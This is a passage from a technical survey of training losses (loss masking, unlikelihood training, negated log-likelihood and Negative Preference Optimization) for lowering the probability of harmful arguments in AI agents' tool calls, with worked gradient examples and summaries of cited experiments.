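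Masking is more vulnerable to the opposite mistake, failing to label a harmful token, because that token then gets the ordinary loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while masking medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filtering much less effective. Marking more tokens as medical made up for a poor classifier if the models were large enough, but it also made them worse at other subjects. A trainer who masks arguments can therefore include doubtful cases, whereas one who penalises them should mark only those that are clearly harmful.

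Rathi and Radford also tried replacing medical tokens with a placeholder, so that the model never saw them. This was harder to reverse than masking the loss. When they fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the model trained with placeholders needed about four times as many tokens as the masked model to catch up with an unfiltered one. Placeholders are a poor fit for agents, however, because an agent has to read dangerous paths and addresses to avoid or correct them.

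### Masking errors in agent transcripts

Researchers who train agents on a stronger model's transcripts face a similar problem, because the transcripts contain mistakes followed by corrections and ordinary training teaches both. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on about 18,000 transcripts of an agent fixing software bugs. They repaired some wrong arguments automatically, such as a request to view lines 345 to 381 of a file with 380 lines. For the remaining mistakes, including failed calls and wrong arguments, they searched the terminal output for error messages and masked the whole response that caused each one. They kept the loss on responses that reproduced a bug or ran tests, since error messages are normal there.

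On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, masking raised the share of issues solved by 2.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger one when the training tasks were ordered from easy to hard. Without that ordering, the gains were 2.4 and 3.0 points.

In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a small agent attempt tasks while a larger model checked every step. When the larger model spotted a mistake, it explained the problem and supplied a correct action. In one shopping task, the user wants a beige bath brush, but the agent decides to look at the green one. In the next step, the larger model points out the mismatch and selects beige. The researchers masked the reasoning and the action in each faulty step and trained on the correction. They added 708 of these transcripts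 to a set of expert transcripts.

*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to invent text-based environments and play through tasks in them. Nearly every transcript had to contain at least two mistakes, such as invalid parameters, and their corrections. *AgentRefine* masked the loss on the whole turn containing a mistake.

| Training data | Test | Errors masked | Errors given the ordinary loss |
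|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 8B model | 42.2% | 40.2% |
| Tao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 32B model | 52.6% | 50.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Average reward on five test sets | 0.672 | 0.665 |
| Chen and colleagues | ALFWorld, familiar household tasks | 0.716 | 0.816 |
| Fu and colleagues | ALFWorld, success rate | 48.5% | 29.9% |
| Fu and colleagues | PDDL planning tasks, success rate | 21.7% | 8.3% |

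In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the correction transcripts raised the average reward much more than the mask did. Adding them without a mask raised it from 0.624 to 0.665, and masking the errors added only 0.007. The mask lowered the score on familiar household tasks. The researchers suggest that these tasks tolerate wrong actions, so a model that has also learned from errors may explore more widely. Masking may have had a much larger effect in Fu and colleagues' experiment because their data contained so many mistakes.

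Other projects apply the same principle to larger or smaller parts of a transcript. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyse satellite and aerial data, masks only the faulty turns. *ReTerm* (2026) uses about 10,000 recoveries to train agents that work in a computer terminal, and masks everything before the recovery begins, including any sound steps. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) similarly masks the text before the corrected continuation in reasoning problems. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Di and colleagues masked wrong first answers to mathematics problems and trained on the critique and revision. Removing the mask lowered their model's scores on every benchmark in that comparison.

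*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a set of experiments in which masking errors made almost no difference to accuracy. The models were pretrained on synthetic arithmetic problems with wrong steps inserted into the solutions, each followed by a marker retracting it. At the highest error rate, a 50% chance of a wrong step at each point, average accuracy was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it. The inserted errors were random, so no particular error became likely, and the models could still favour correct steps.

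The mask did matter when the researchers pretrained a model on clean solutions and then fine-tuned only a small set of added weights on the data with errors. With the smallest set, accuracy was 85.2% without the mask and 90.5% with it, both below the 91.8% the model had scored before fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues point out that their own result contradicts the finding that masks are unnecessary. In any case, the arithmetic result offers little reassurance about dangerous tool calls, because a model can retract a wrong line of arithmetic and still reach the right answer, but it cannot retract a deletion.

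The errors in these agent experiments were failures at the task, not dangerous acts. A command that deletes `/srv/app` usually succeeds and prints no error message, so a filter like the one in SWE-Lego would leave the call in the training loss. A checker that compares each action with the user's request, as in Chen and colleagues' method, could catch it. The experiments also masked whole responses or turns, so their gains don't show how well masking a single argument would work.

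### When zero loss is enough

Zero loss is enough when the danger comes from the training data rather than the model. If the model almost never writes the harmful argument in the relevant context, masking prevents it from becoming more likely through imitation. A trainer can check this before training by measuring the probability of each harmful token under teacher forcing. A token with a probability of one in a million needs little more than a mask, but masking may leave a token at 11% near 11%.

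Masking can also be enough when a model already tends to produce harmful arguments, if the data contain safe calls in the same contexts. The trainer can then measure the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Masking is safer than unlikelihood training when the labels are unreliable.

A loss that lowers the harmful argument's probability is needed when the model already tends to write that argument and training on safe calls leaves its probability too high. The acceptable probability depends on whether the agent can undo the action. Learning to recover helps after a mistyped search query, but it does little for a deleted folder without a backup. In the experiment with authors' names, the model still wrote a name in 4.1% of answers after masking and 1.5% after the unlikelihood loss. If the same rates applied to deletions, about 41 of every 1,000 would destroy an application after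 masking, and about 15 would after the unlikelihood loss.

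## The unlikelihood loss

For a penalised token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

L_UL = −log(1 − p)

Here 1 − p is the probability that the model writes anything else, so reducing the loss makes some other token more likely. For the closing quotation mark after `/srv/app`, with its probability of 11%, the loss is 0.12. Over a whole transcript with a loss mask m_t, it becomes

L_UL = −Σ_t m_t log(1 − p_t) / Σ_t m_t

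where p_t is the probability of the recorded token at position t.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed the loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. SLUNG later applied it to toxic text and SafeCoder to insecure code. Welleck and colleagues' version can penalise any list of candidate tokens at a position, whether or not they occur in the text. A trainer can therefore keep the safe call `delete(path="/srv/app/cache")` in the transcript, apply the ordinary loss to `/cache`, and penalise the quotation mark that would end the path at `/srv/app` as a candidate at the same position. The harmful call doesn't have to appear in the data, which also removes the problem of its neutral tokens. This works only for the first differing token, because any later token of a harmful value follows text that the safe transcript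 doesn't contain.

### How the loss moves the logits

The derivative of the loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). The derivative of p is p(1 − p) with respect to the penalised token's own logit, and −p·p_j with respect to the logit of another token j. Multiplying these gives

∂L_UL / ∂z_i = p if i is the penalised token, and −p_j · p/(1 − p) if i is another token j

Training moves each logit against its gradient, which pushes the penalised token's logit down with strength p and every other logit up. The probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − p, so the upward pushes on their logits add up to p, and no logit receives a push larger than p.

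In the deletion example, the pushes at the position after `/srv/app` are as follows:

| Loss | `/cache` | Closing quotation mark | `/logs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on `/cache` | +0.156 | −0.114 | −0.042 |
| Unlikelihood loss on the quotation mark | +0.109 | −0.114 | +0.005 |
| Both, with equal weight | +0.265 | −0.228 | −0.037 |

Without weighting, the two losses lower the quotation mark's logit equally. If the penalty has weight α, the combined gradient on that logit is (1 + α)p, as Welleck and colleagues also derive. The penalty contributes more when its weight is larger or when the data contain no safe call with the same beginning.

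The push fades as the token becomes rare, so the loss is self-limiting, unlike the negated log-likelihood, which keeps pushing at nearly full strength however small p is. But this also means the loss does very little about rare accidents. A harmful path that the agent chooses once in 10,000 deletions gets a push of 0.0001. If the logits could move independently, halving that 0.01% probability would take roughly a thousand times as many training steps as halving one of 11%.

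Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, object that the unlikelihood loss also raises irrelevant tokens. In the table, `/logs` does go up under the penalty alone. When the ordinary loss is added at equal weight, irrelevant tokens go up only if the penalised token's probability is above one half.

Their other objection is that penalising several tokens separately at the same position can make one of them more likely. Suppose a trainer penalises the openings of two outside addresses, one with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.2. The penalty on the first pushes all other tokens up. It pushes the second up with a strength of 0.3, which outweighs the downward push of 0.2 from the second's own penalty. Penalising the combined probability, −log(1 − 0.6 − 0.2), avoids this because it pushes each token down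 with a strength equal to its own probability.

Jiang and colleagues propose a contrastive loss, log(1 + exp(z_neg − z_pos)), which lowers the bad token's logit and raises the good token's by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. With logits of 1 for the quotation mark and 3 for `/cache`, each push would be 0.12. This loss suits pairs of calls with one clear safe continuation, but a wrong recipient may have many acceptable alternatives.

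### Infinite loss, finite gradient

As p approaches 1, the loss grows without limit, but the push does not:

| p | Loss | p/(1 − p) | Push down on the penalised token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | About 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

Another way to write the loss makes this easier to see. If S is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, then

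−log(1 − p) = log(1 + exp(z − S))

When z is far above S, the loss is almost equal to z − S, a straight line with slope 1. The slope never exceeds 1, and the loss approaches infinity only if the logit does.

The gradients do not explode, although two papers from 2026 warn that they do. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50,000 correct solutions with the ordinary loss and on 50,000 wrong ones with the unlikelihood loss. They derive the same two gradients as above and note that the factor p/(1 − p) is 99 when p is 0.99. They conclude that the pushes on the other tokens approach infinity as p approaches 1. But each of those pushes is also multiplied by p_j, the probability of the token being pushed. When the penalised token has 99% of the probability, the others share the remaining 1%, so their pushes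 add up to 99 × 0.01, or 0.99.

The factor of 99 is a real imbalance between the two losses. On a token with probability 0.99, the ordinary loss pushes the probability up with strength 0.01, and the unlikelihood loss pushes it down with strength 0.99. Mu and colleagues chose wrong solutions that the model found highly probable and penalised every token in them, including any correct steps. Even without an explosion, these penalties could easily overwhelm what the model learns from correct solutions.

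The penalty had a weight of only 0.0001. Tripling the weight reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 35.4% to 26.7%, but quintupling it gave 30.2%. The model was clearly sensitive to the weight, although the partial recovery is hard to explain if gradients simply grow with the weight. Even at the best weight, the penalty brought little benefit. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 26.2% without the penalty and 25.6% with it. After a further round of reinforcement learning, it was 28.4% without the penalty and 29.0% with it.

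*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes gradient explosions on tokens, such as punctuation, that a model predicts with near certainty. But its appendix derives a push of G·p, where G is a weight between 0 and 1, so the push cannot exceed 1 either. The paper is right that the penalty is strongest on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. In a tool call, these are mostly brackets, quotation marks and argument names.

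The bound applies to one position. If the trainer sums the penalties instead of averaging them, the gradients from many high-probability tokens can still add up to a large update.

### Rounding and clamps

Rounding can still produce an infinite gradient. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. The program then takes the logarithm of zero, which makes the loss infinite and can make the gradient infinite or undefined. One such value can ruin all the model's weights in a single update. The problem comes from the order of the arithmetic, and computing the loss as log(1 + exp(z − S)) with a numerically stable function avoids it.

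*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a milder rounding problem with the softmax function. Limited precision made the gradients wrong for 30–40% of tokens, often those in chat templates or programming syntax. Recalculating the gradient of the most probable token in 64-bit arithmetic made much less difference than the paper's other numerical fixes because the affected gradients were tiny. These errors may matter more in unlikelihood training, where a confident token gets the largest gradient rather than the smallest.

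A common safeguard is a clamp, which replaces 1 − p with a small constant ε whenever it falls below ε. With ε = 0.00001, the loss can't exceed about 11.5. Once the clamp applies, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. The gradient on the token's logit therefore drops from almost 1 at p = 0.99998 to zero at p = 0.999995. This removes the penalty for the harmful arguments that the model is most likely to write. An agent could easily reach such a high probability after writing "I will delete `/srv/app`" in its reasoning.

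The formulas in Welleck et al. and Mu et al. contain no clamp, so anyone reusing an implementation has to check the code for one. Counting the penalised tokens with a loss of exactly −log ε shows how many the clamp affects. Other losses at the same position can still change the probabilities of these tokens. For example, the ordinary loss on `/cache` lowers the probability of the quotation mark even when the clamp has disabled the penalty.

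### Penalising repetition

Language models in 2019 often got stuck repeating the same words. In one published example, a model continuing a sentence about a song's languages wrote "Portuguese" over and over. Welleck and colleagues, who reported the example, trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it add 100 words to 50-word passages. With greedy search, which always takes the most probable next word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

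The penalty has two versions. At each position in recorded text, the token-level version applies the ordinary loss to the correct next word and penalises every word that appeared earlier in the passage, unless it is the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model writes its own continuation, and the penalty applies to each word that belongs to a repeated four-word sequence. Training switched at random between sequence-level and ordinary updates, for a total of only 1,500 updates.

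| Training | Duplicates, greedy search | Duplicates, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

Beam search tracks several promising continuations and picks the most probable one at the end. Human raters preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 41 of 50 comparisons. They preferred the model with only the token-level penalty in 17 of 30, a result that could easily be due to chance.

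The sequence-level penalty also worked on OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2. Duplicates fell from 50.6% to 4.2%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles reduced them only to 46.0%. Perplexity was worse with the penalty, at 18.49 compared with 15.82 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller GPT-2 and found the same order. Duplicates were 50.9% after ordinary training, 33.9% with the token-level penalty and 14.4% with both penalties. They had to cut the learning rate to a tenth for the sequence-level stage, because otherwise the model produced long ungrammatical repetitions, which the penalty was meant to remove. Their contrastive loss reduced duplicates to 0.8%, but it also penalised a different set of tokens, so the improvement may not come from the loss alone.

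### Why the model's own text worked better

Welleck and colleagues attribute the advantage of the sequence-level penalty to a mismatch between training and use. Recorded text almost never contains loops, so a penalty on recorded text can't teach the model what to do after it has written the same phrase twice. The sequence-level penalty applies to the model's own continuations, where such repetition does occur.

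The gradient suggests a second reason. The push on each word equals its probability of coming next, which is almost zero for most of the earlier words in recorded text. Under greedy search, every word in the model's own continuation was the most probable one at that point, so these words tend to have high probabilities and receive strong pushes.

The two versions also penalise different words, and an additional experiment helps separate the effect of this choice from the effect of using the model's own text. Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the words in the model's continuations, which reduced duplicates on the validation data from 42.9% to 25.3%, slightly below the 27.4% of the token-level penalty. Penalising the repeated words reduced duplicates to 13.0%. Part of the gain therefore came from training on the model's own text and part from penalising the repeated words. When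 they penalised a random 90% instead, greedy continuations had as many duplicates as before and only half as many different words.

*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) added reinforcement learning to the sequence-level penalty, with a reward that rises as repetition falls. On a small GPT-2, duplicates under greedy search fell from 5.6% with the penalty alone to between 0.5% and 0.9% with the reward added. When the model sampled from its eight most probable tokens, the penalty alone did about as well, at 0.8%. A reward needs no list of bad tokens, which would help when a sandbox can detect that a folder has disappeared but can't identify the token responsible. In the paper's experiments, giving one reward to the whole text worked better than giving a separate reward to each token.

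These experiments measured repetition in small models, so applying their results to tool calls is an inference. They suggest that an agent should write its own arguments during training where possible. Sampling complete transcripts would take a lot of compute when harmful calls are rare. A trainer could instead take a recorded transcript up to `delete(path="`, as Welleck and colleagues did with 50-word openings, and let the model complete the path a thousand times. A checker would identify the harmful paths, and the penalty would apply to their decisive tokens. This captures the agent's real mistakes in the argument, but not the earlier decisions that led it to call the deletion tool.

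### A recipient in three tokens

A penalty on a whole argument value can fall nearly entirely on the wrong tokens. Suppose an agent asked to email Dana starts to write a three-token outside address only 2% of the time. The unlikelihood push on each token equals that token's probability. The last column shows the effect of one large training step that lowers each token's logit, relative to the alternatives, by twice the push.

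| Token | Probability | Share of the total push | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `accounts` | 0.02 | 1% | 0.019 |
| `@outside` | 0.95 | 51% | 0.74 |
| `.example` | 0.90 | 48% | 0.60 |

Training lowers the probability of the complete address from 1.7% to 0.9%, but the agent still starts the address almost as often as before. In 1.1% of cases, up from 0.3%, it now writes `accounts` and then completes a different address. A test that looks only for the original address would miss these cases. Some of the new addresses may not exist, and others may belong to strangers. The model has also become worse at completing the original address in legitimate emails.

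Masking everything except `accounts` removes the damage, but it leaves a push of only 0.02, which the trainer can strengthen by raising the weight.

When the decisive token is hard to identify, the trainer could penalise the probability of the whole value. If P is the product of the token probabilities, the loss is −log(1 − P), and the push on the token at position t is

P/(1 − P) · (1 − p_t)

The factor 1 − p_t is large for tokens that the model was unlikely to choose and almost zero for tokens it was nearly certain of. In the email example, `accounts` would receive 87% of the total push. A shared beginning such as `/srv` would receive little push, as long as the model is nearly certain of it. The total push is again only about 0.02, so this loss also needs a larger weight. These results follow from the algebra, but no experiment appears to have tested them on tool calls.

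### A loss that spares confident tokens

Pei and colleagues use a different remedy for penalties on confident tokens. Their method, Negative Self-Distillation, trains a model to solve mathematics problems by moving it away from flawed reasoning, without using correct answers. It chooses the tokens to penalise as follows:

1. The model writes a solution to a problem.
2. The model then writes an instruction designed to cause a mistake, such as a description of a student who skips a necessary check.
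3. A frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of each token in the solution twice, with the instruction in its prompt and without it.
4. The token's weight, or gate, is the amount by which the instruction raised its probability, or zero if the probability didn't rise: G_t = max(0, p_neg − p_ref).

They then pass the unlikelihood loss through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps it below 1. The result simplifies to

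L_t = G_t / (2 − p)

where p is the current model's probability for the token. Its gradient on the token's logit is

G_t · p(1 − p) / (2 − p)²

The derivative of this expression with respect to p is proportional to 2 − 3p, so the push is strongest at p = 2/3, close to the figure of about 0.6 that Pei and colleagues give. With a gate of 1, the two losses compare as follows:

| p | Push from −log(1 − p) | Push from 1/(2 − p) |
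|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.027 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.111 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

The bounded loss is at least four times weaker everywhere, so some of its stability may come from smaller updates. It would also do little for the three-token address, since the share of `accounts` would rise only from 1% to 4%.

Negative Self-Distillation improved average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for one with 8 billion. But Pei and colleagues did not run the benchmarks with the plain unlikelihood loss in place of the bounded one. The gains therefore support the method as a whole but provide little evidence about the choice of loss.

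The method also needs a KL loss that keeps the model near its original behaviour. When Pei and colleagues left it out for the 4-billion-parameter model, training oscillated and then collapsed after about 120 updates, even though the penalty was bounded.

One test of the gate compared the average weight on style tokens, such as punctuation and common words, with the average weight on task tokens, such as digits and operators. Style tokens received 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight, depending on the instruction. This was better than a competing method's ratio of 5.4, but the gate still gave more weight to the tokens it was meant to filter out. For tool calls, a trainer should probably also use a parser to restrict the gate to argument values.

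Replacing the instruction that described a flaw with an unrelated Wikipedia passage also gave competitive results. The gate may therefore select tokens that become more likely under any distraction, not specifically those that belong to a mistake.

A similar gate could find dangerous arguments without needing a safe counterpart for each call. Suppose an instruction to be careless raises the probability of the closing quotation mark after `/srv/app` from 11% to 60%, while `/srv` stays at 99%. The quotation mark would get a weight of 0.49 and `/srv` a weight of zero.

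The trainer would have to choose the two prompts carefully. In the email example, if both prompts contain the document with the outside address and only one encourages carelessness, the model can complete the address equally well in both cases, and the weight should fall mainly on `accounts`. If one prompt omitted the document, the model couldn't predict what follows `accounts` from that prompt, so the gate would also give `@outside` and `.example` large weights.

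The bounded loss pushes only weakly on confident tokens, so its suitability depends on how reliable the mask is. The weak push prevents damage when an automatic gate sometimes marks brackets and quotation marks by mistake, but it can protect the harmful argument itself when a person has checked the mask. For example, if the agent's reasoning has already settled on `/srv/app` and the quotation mark has a probability of 99%, the bounded loss pushes that token down with a strength of 0.01, about a hundredth of the push from the plain unlikelihood loss.

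## Negated log-likelihood and its missing lower bound

A trainer can also discourage a token by reversing the sign of the ordinary loss. The result is the negated log-likelihood:

L_neg = Σ_t m_t log p_t / Σ_t m_t

Many papers use the term "gradient ascent" for training on this loss, because it raises the ordinary loss instead of lowering it. Most of the evidence about it comes from machine unlearning, where researchers try to make a trained model forget private or copyrighted text. It is attractive for tool calls mainly because it pushes hard on rare tokens, where the unlikelihood loss is weak.

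The gradient is the ordinary one with its sign reversed:

∂ log p / ∂z_i = 1 − p if i is the penalised token, and −p_j if i is another token j

Training therefore pushes the penalised token's logit down with strength 1 − p and every other logit up with strength equal to that token's probability. In the deletion example, the closing quotation mark after `/srv/app` has a probability of 11%, so its logit gets a downward push of 0.886, compared with 0.114 from the unlikelihood loss. The logits for `/cache` and `/logs` get upward pushes of 0.844 and 0.042.

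As the quotation mark's probability p falls, the gradient on its logit grows towards 1. The loss has no minimum where training could settle, because p can always get smaller.

### What "unbounded" means here

Papers often call this loss unbounded or explosive, which can mean several different things:

- The loss has no lower bound. It is −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −13.8 when p is one in a million, and it continues towards minus infinity.
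- The derivative with respect to p has no upper bound. It equals 1/p, which is a million when p is one in a million.
- The gradient on the logit never fades. It equals 1 − p, so it can't exceed 1, but it stays close to 1 however rare the token becomes.

The factor 1/p cancels before it reaches the model's weights. Training changes the weights through the logits, and the chain rule multiplies 1/p by p(1 − p), which leaves 1 − p. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured the gradient across all of a model's weights in reinforcement learning, which uses the same gradient of log p, and found that its size was roughly proportional to 1 − p.

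A single update is therefore no larger than usual, but the damage builds up because full-sized updates continue long after the token's probability has become negligible. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), an unlearning study, left plain gradient ascent out of its main comparison of 14 methods because the model's loss on text it was supposed to remember exploded within tens of steps and its general usefulness score fell to 0.000.

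The negated log-likelihood and the unlikelihood loss have a simple relationship. Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to any of the model's weights. Then

∇ log p = ∇p / p

∇(−log(1 − p)) = ∇p / (1 − p) = [p / (1 − p)] · ∇ log p

At a single token, the two losses move the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the movement. The sizes are equal when the token's probability p is 0.5. The unlikelihood loss moves the model more when p is higher, and the negated log-likelihood moves it more when p is lower.

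| p | log p | 1/p | Push from log p | Push from −log(1 − p) | p/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

### The three-token recipient again

When a mask covers several tokens, each token has its own factor p/(1 − p), so the two losses divide their effort differently. The unlikelihood loss spent only 1% of its push on `accounts`, the token that starts the outside address. The negated log-likelihood gives these results for the same address and the same large training step:

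| Token | Probability | Push | Share of the total push | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `accounts` | 0.02 | 0.98 | 87% | 0.003 |
| `@outside` | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4% | 0.95 |
| `.example` | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.88 |

The probability of the complete address falls from 1.7% to 0.2%, and the model can still finish the address in a legitimate email. The 87% share is the same as for the penalty on the whole value, −log(1 − P), because the log p terms sum to log P and the identity above also applies to P.

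With this loss, a mask that is too wide therefore causes little trouble if the extra tokens are predictable, such as brackets and argument names. It causes much more trouble if they are rare but harmless. For example, if the mask covers an unusual project name that the user typed correctly, the loss may push the name down harder than the dangerous token next to it.

### Calls that the model never makes

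Suppose a trainer writes `delete(path="/srv/app")` into the data, but the model would end the path there only once in a million attempts. The unlikelihood loss barely changes this probability, whereas the negated log-likelihood halves it about as quickly as it would halve a probability of 1%.

Negated log-likelihood pushes down the probability of a dangerous argument just as strongly when that probability has already fallen to one in a trillion. Halving such a small risk achieves little, but each step is still a full-sized update to weights that the model also uses for everything else.

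*Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent makes the weights and gradients in feedforward layers grow excessively. Its experiments confirmed the growth in models trained through small added weight matrices, even when training included an ordinary loss on text to be retained. The growth was far smaller in attention layers. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds the most damage in the layers closest to the input, which it associates with general knowledge. It attributes this damage to the extra weight gradient ascent gives to tokens that already have low probability.

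A trainer can avoid much of this by first measuring each harmful token's probability and penalising only tokens above a chosen threshold. The same threshold can end the penalty during training. For example, replacing log p with max(log p, log 0.0001) gives the loss a lower bound and removes its gradient once the token's probability p falls below 0.0001. This suggestion is untested for tool calls, and a token can become likely again after its penalty stops, so the trainer would have to keep measuring its probability.

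### The squeezing effect

When a penalty lowers one token's probability, other tokens must gain what it loses. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) show that the gain goes mainly to the most likely of the other tokens, and that many of the rest also lose probability. They call this the squeezing effect.

It follows from the upward pushes. Each unpenalised logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the leading token's logit rises most. A token whose logit rises more slowly than the average still loses probability. For a small step with penalised token y, the probability of another token i rises only if

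p_i > Σ_{j≠y} p_j² − p_y(1 − p_y)

If all tokens are equally likely, the right-hand side is zero and every other token gains probability. If y is very unlikely, the last term is close to zero, and only the most likely tokens exceed the threshold. The effect is therefore worst for tokens that the model hardly ever writes.

Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a small classifier that had 50 possible outputs. When they penalised the most likely output, its probability moved to the next most likely few. When they penalised an output with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely output gained probability and all the others lost it, including some that had been fairly likely.

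An email example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong for an agent. Asked to write to Dana, the agent starts the recipient with `accounts` 60% of the time, with `dana` 39% of the time and with something else in the remaining 1%. The trainer doesn't know about `accounts`, but has added a synthetic harmful call whose address starts with `billing`, a token with a probability of only 0.001%. Five large steps of gradient ascent on `billing`, with logits that move independently, have this effect:

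| First token | Before | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| `accounts` | 60% | 94% |
| `dana` | 39% | 6% |
| `billing` | 0.001% | Almost zero |

The penalty removed a harmless possibility and made the real mistake much more common. Five steps of the same size with the unlikelihood loss would change the probabilities of `accounts` and `dana` by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. By the identity above, these steps would shift probability in the same direction, but the factor p/(1 − p) makes the shift tiny.

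Adding the ordinary loss on `dana` at the same position solves this problem. With equal weights, the two losses combine into

log p_billing − log p_dana = z_billing − z_dana

which pushes `billing` down with strength 1, pushes `dana` up with strength 1 and leaves `accounts` alone. The combined loss still has no lower bound. The contrastive loss of Jiang and colleagues puts the same difference inside log(1 + exp(·)), which gives it a minimum of zero. Both options need a safe call that shares the text before the harmful token. Ren and Sutherland point out that the upward and downward pressures cancel when the contexts are identical, but squeezing still dominates when they are dissimilar.

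They also looked for the effect in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters during DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected responses. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), all the responses they tracked, including the preferred ones, became less likely, while the total log-probability of the model's top choices at each position rose from −113 to −63. The model was becoming more certain of the output it already rated most likely, whether or not people preferred it.

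Their remedy was to train on the rejected responses with the ordinary loss before starting DPO, so that the later penalty would fall on likely text. After four epochs of DPO, this model's responses beat those of a conventionally trained model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. For dangerous tool calls, the remedy would mean first teaching the agent to make them, which seems hard to justify when the later penalty may not fully undo that training.

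Squeezing may not explain what happens in training that combines several losses. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether the downward part of each update moved the model towards the responses it gave at the end of training. It consistently did in unlearning with only a downward loss, but in DPO it did so only late in training and only for prompts from a different dataset. When they trained a Gemma model on function calls with reinforcement learning, the downward part mostly opposed the movement towards the final responses. The penalties in that experiment covered whole responses, so a penalty on one argument could behave differently.

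### Negative Preference Optimization

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) documented the collapse of gradient ascent and proposed a replacement loss. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all the authors and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The goal was a model that behaves as if it had never seen those authors.

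Gradient ascent briefly moved the model towards this goal and then ruined the model. When the model was trained to forget 1% of the authors, it came closest at the sixth update and deteriorated sharply afterwards. Its general usefulness fell quickly to zero, and it ended up writing gibberish. Stopping early can help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict the right moment.

Their replacement, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), keeps the part of the DPO loss that concerns rejected responses. With r = π/π_ref, the current probability of the unwanted response divided by its probability under a reference model, the loss is

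L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

It can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of log π multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training r is 1, so W is 1 and NPO is identical to gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the response becomes less likely. The constant β controls how quickly:

| Current probability, relative to the start | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
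|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| One hundredth | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| One millionth | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

Let D be the total fall in log π since training began. Under gradient ascent, D grows by a roughly constant amount c per step, so it is proportional to the number of steps t. Under NPO, the growth per step is cW, which is close to 2c·e^(−βD) once D is large. Solving for D gives approximately

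D ≈ (1/β) log(1 + 2βct)

so D grows only logarithmically. If c is 1, gradient ascent takes 10 steps to reach D = 10, and NPO takes about 11,000 with β = 1 but only about 14 with β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues proved the same contrast for logistic regression, a much simpler model, where the distance from the initial weights grows linearly under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO.

On TOFU, only NPO-based methods made the model forget 5% of the authors well enough that a statistical test could not distinguish it from a model that had never seen them. At 10%, NPO needed an added retain loss, the ordinary loss on text the model should remember. With carefully chosen loss weights, this combination could make the model forget even 90% of the authors.

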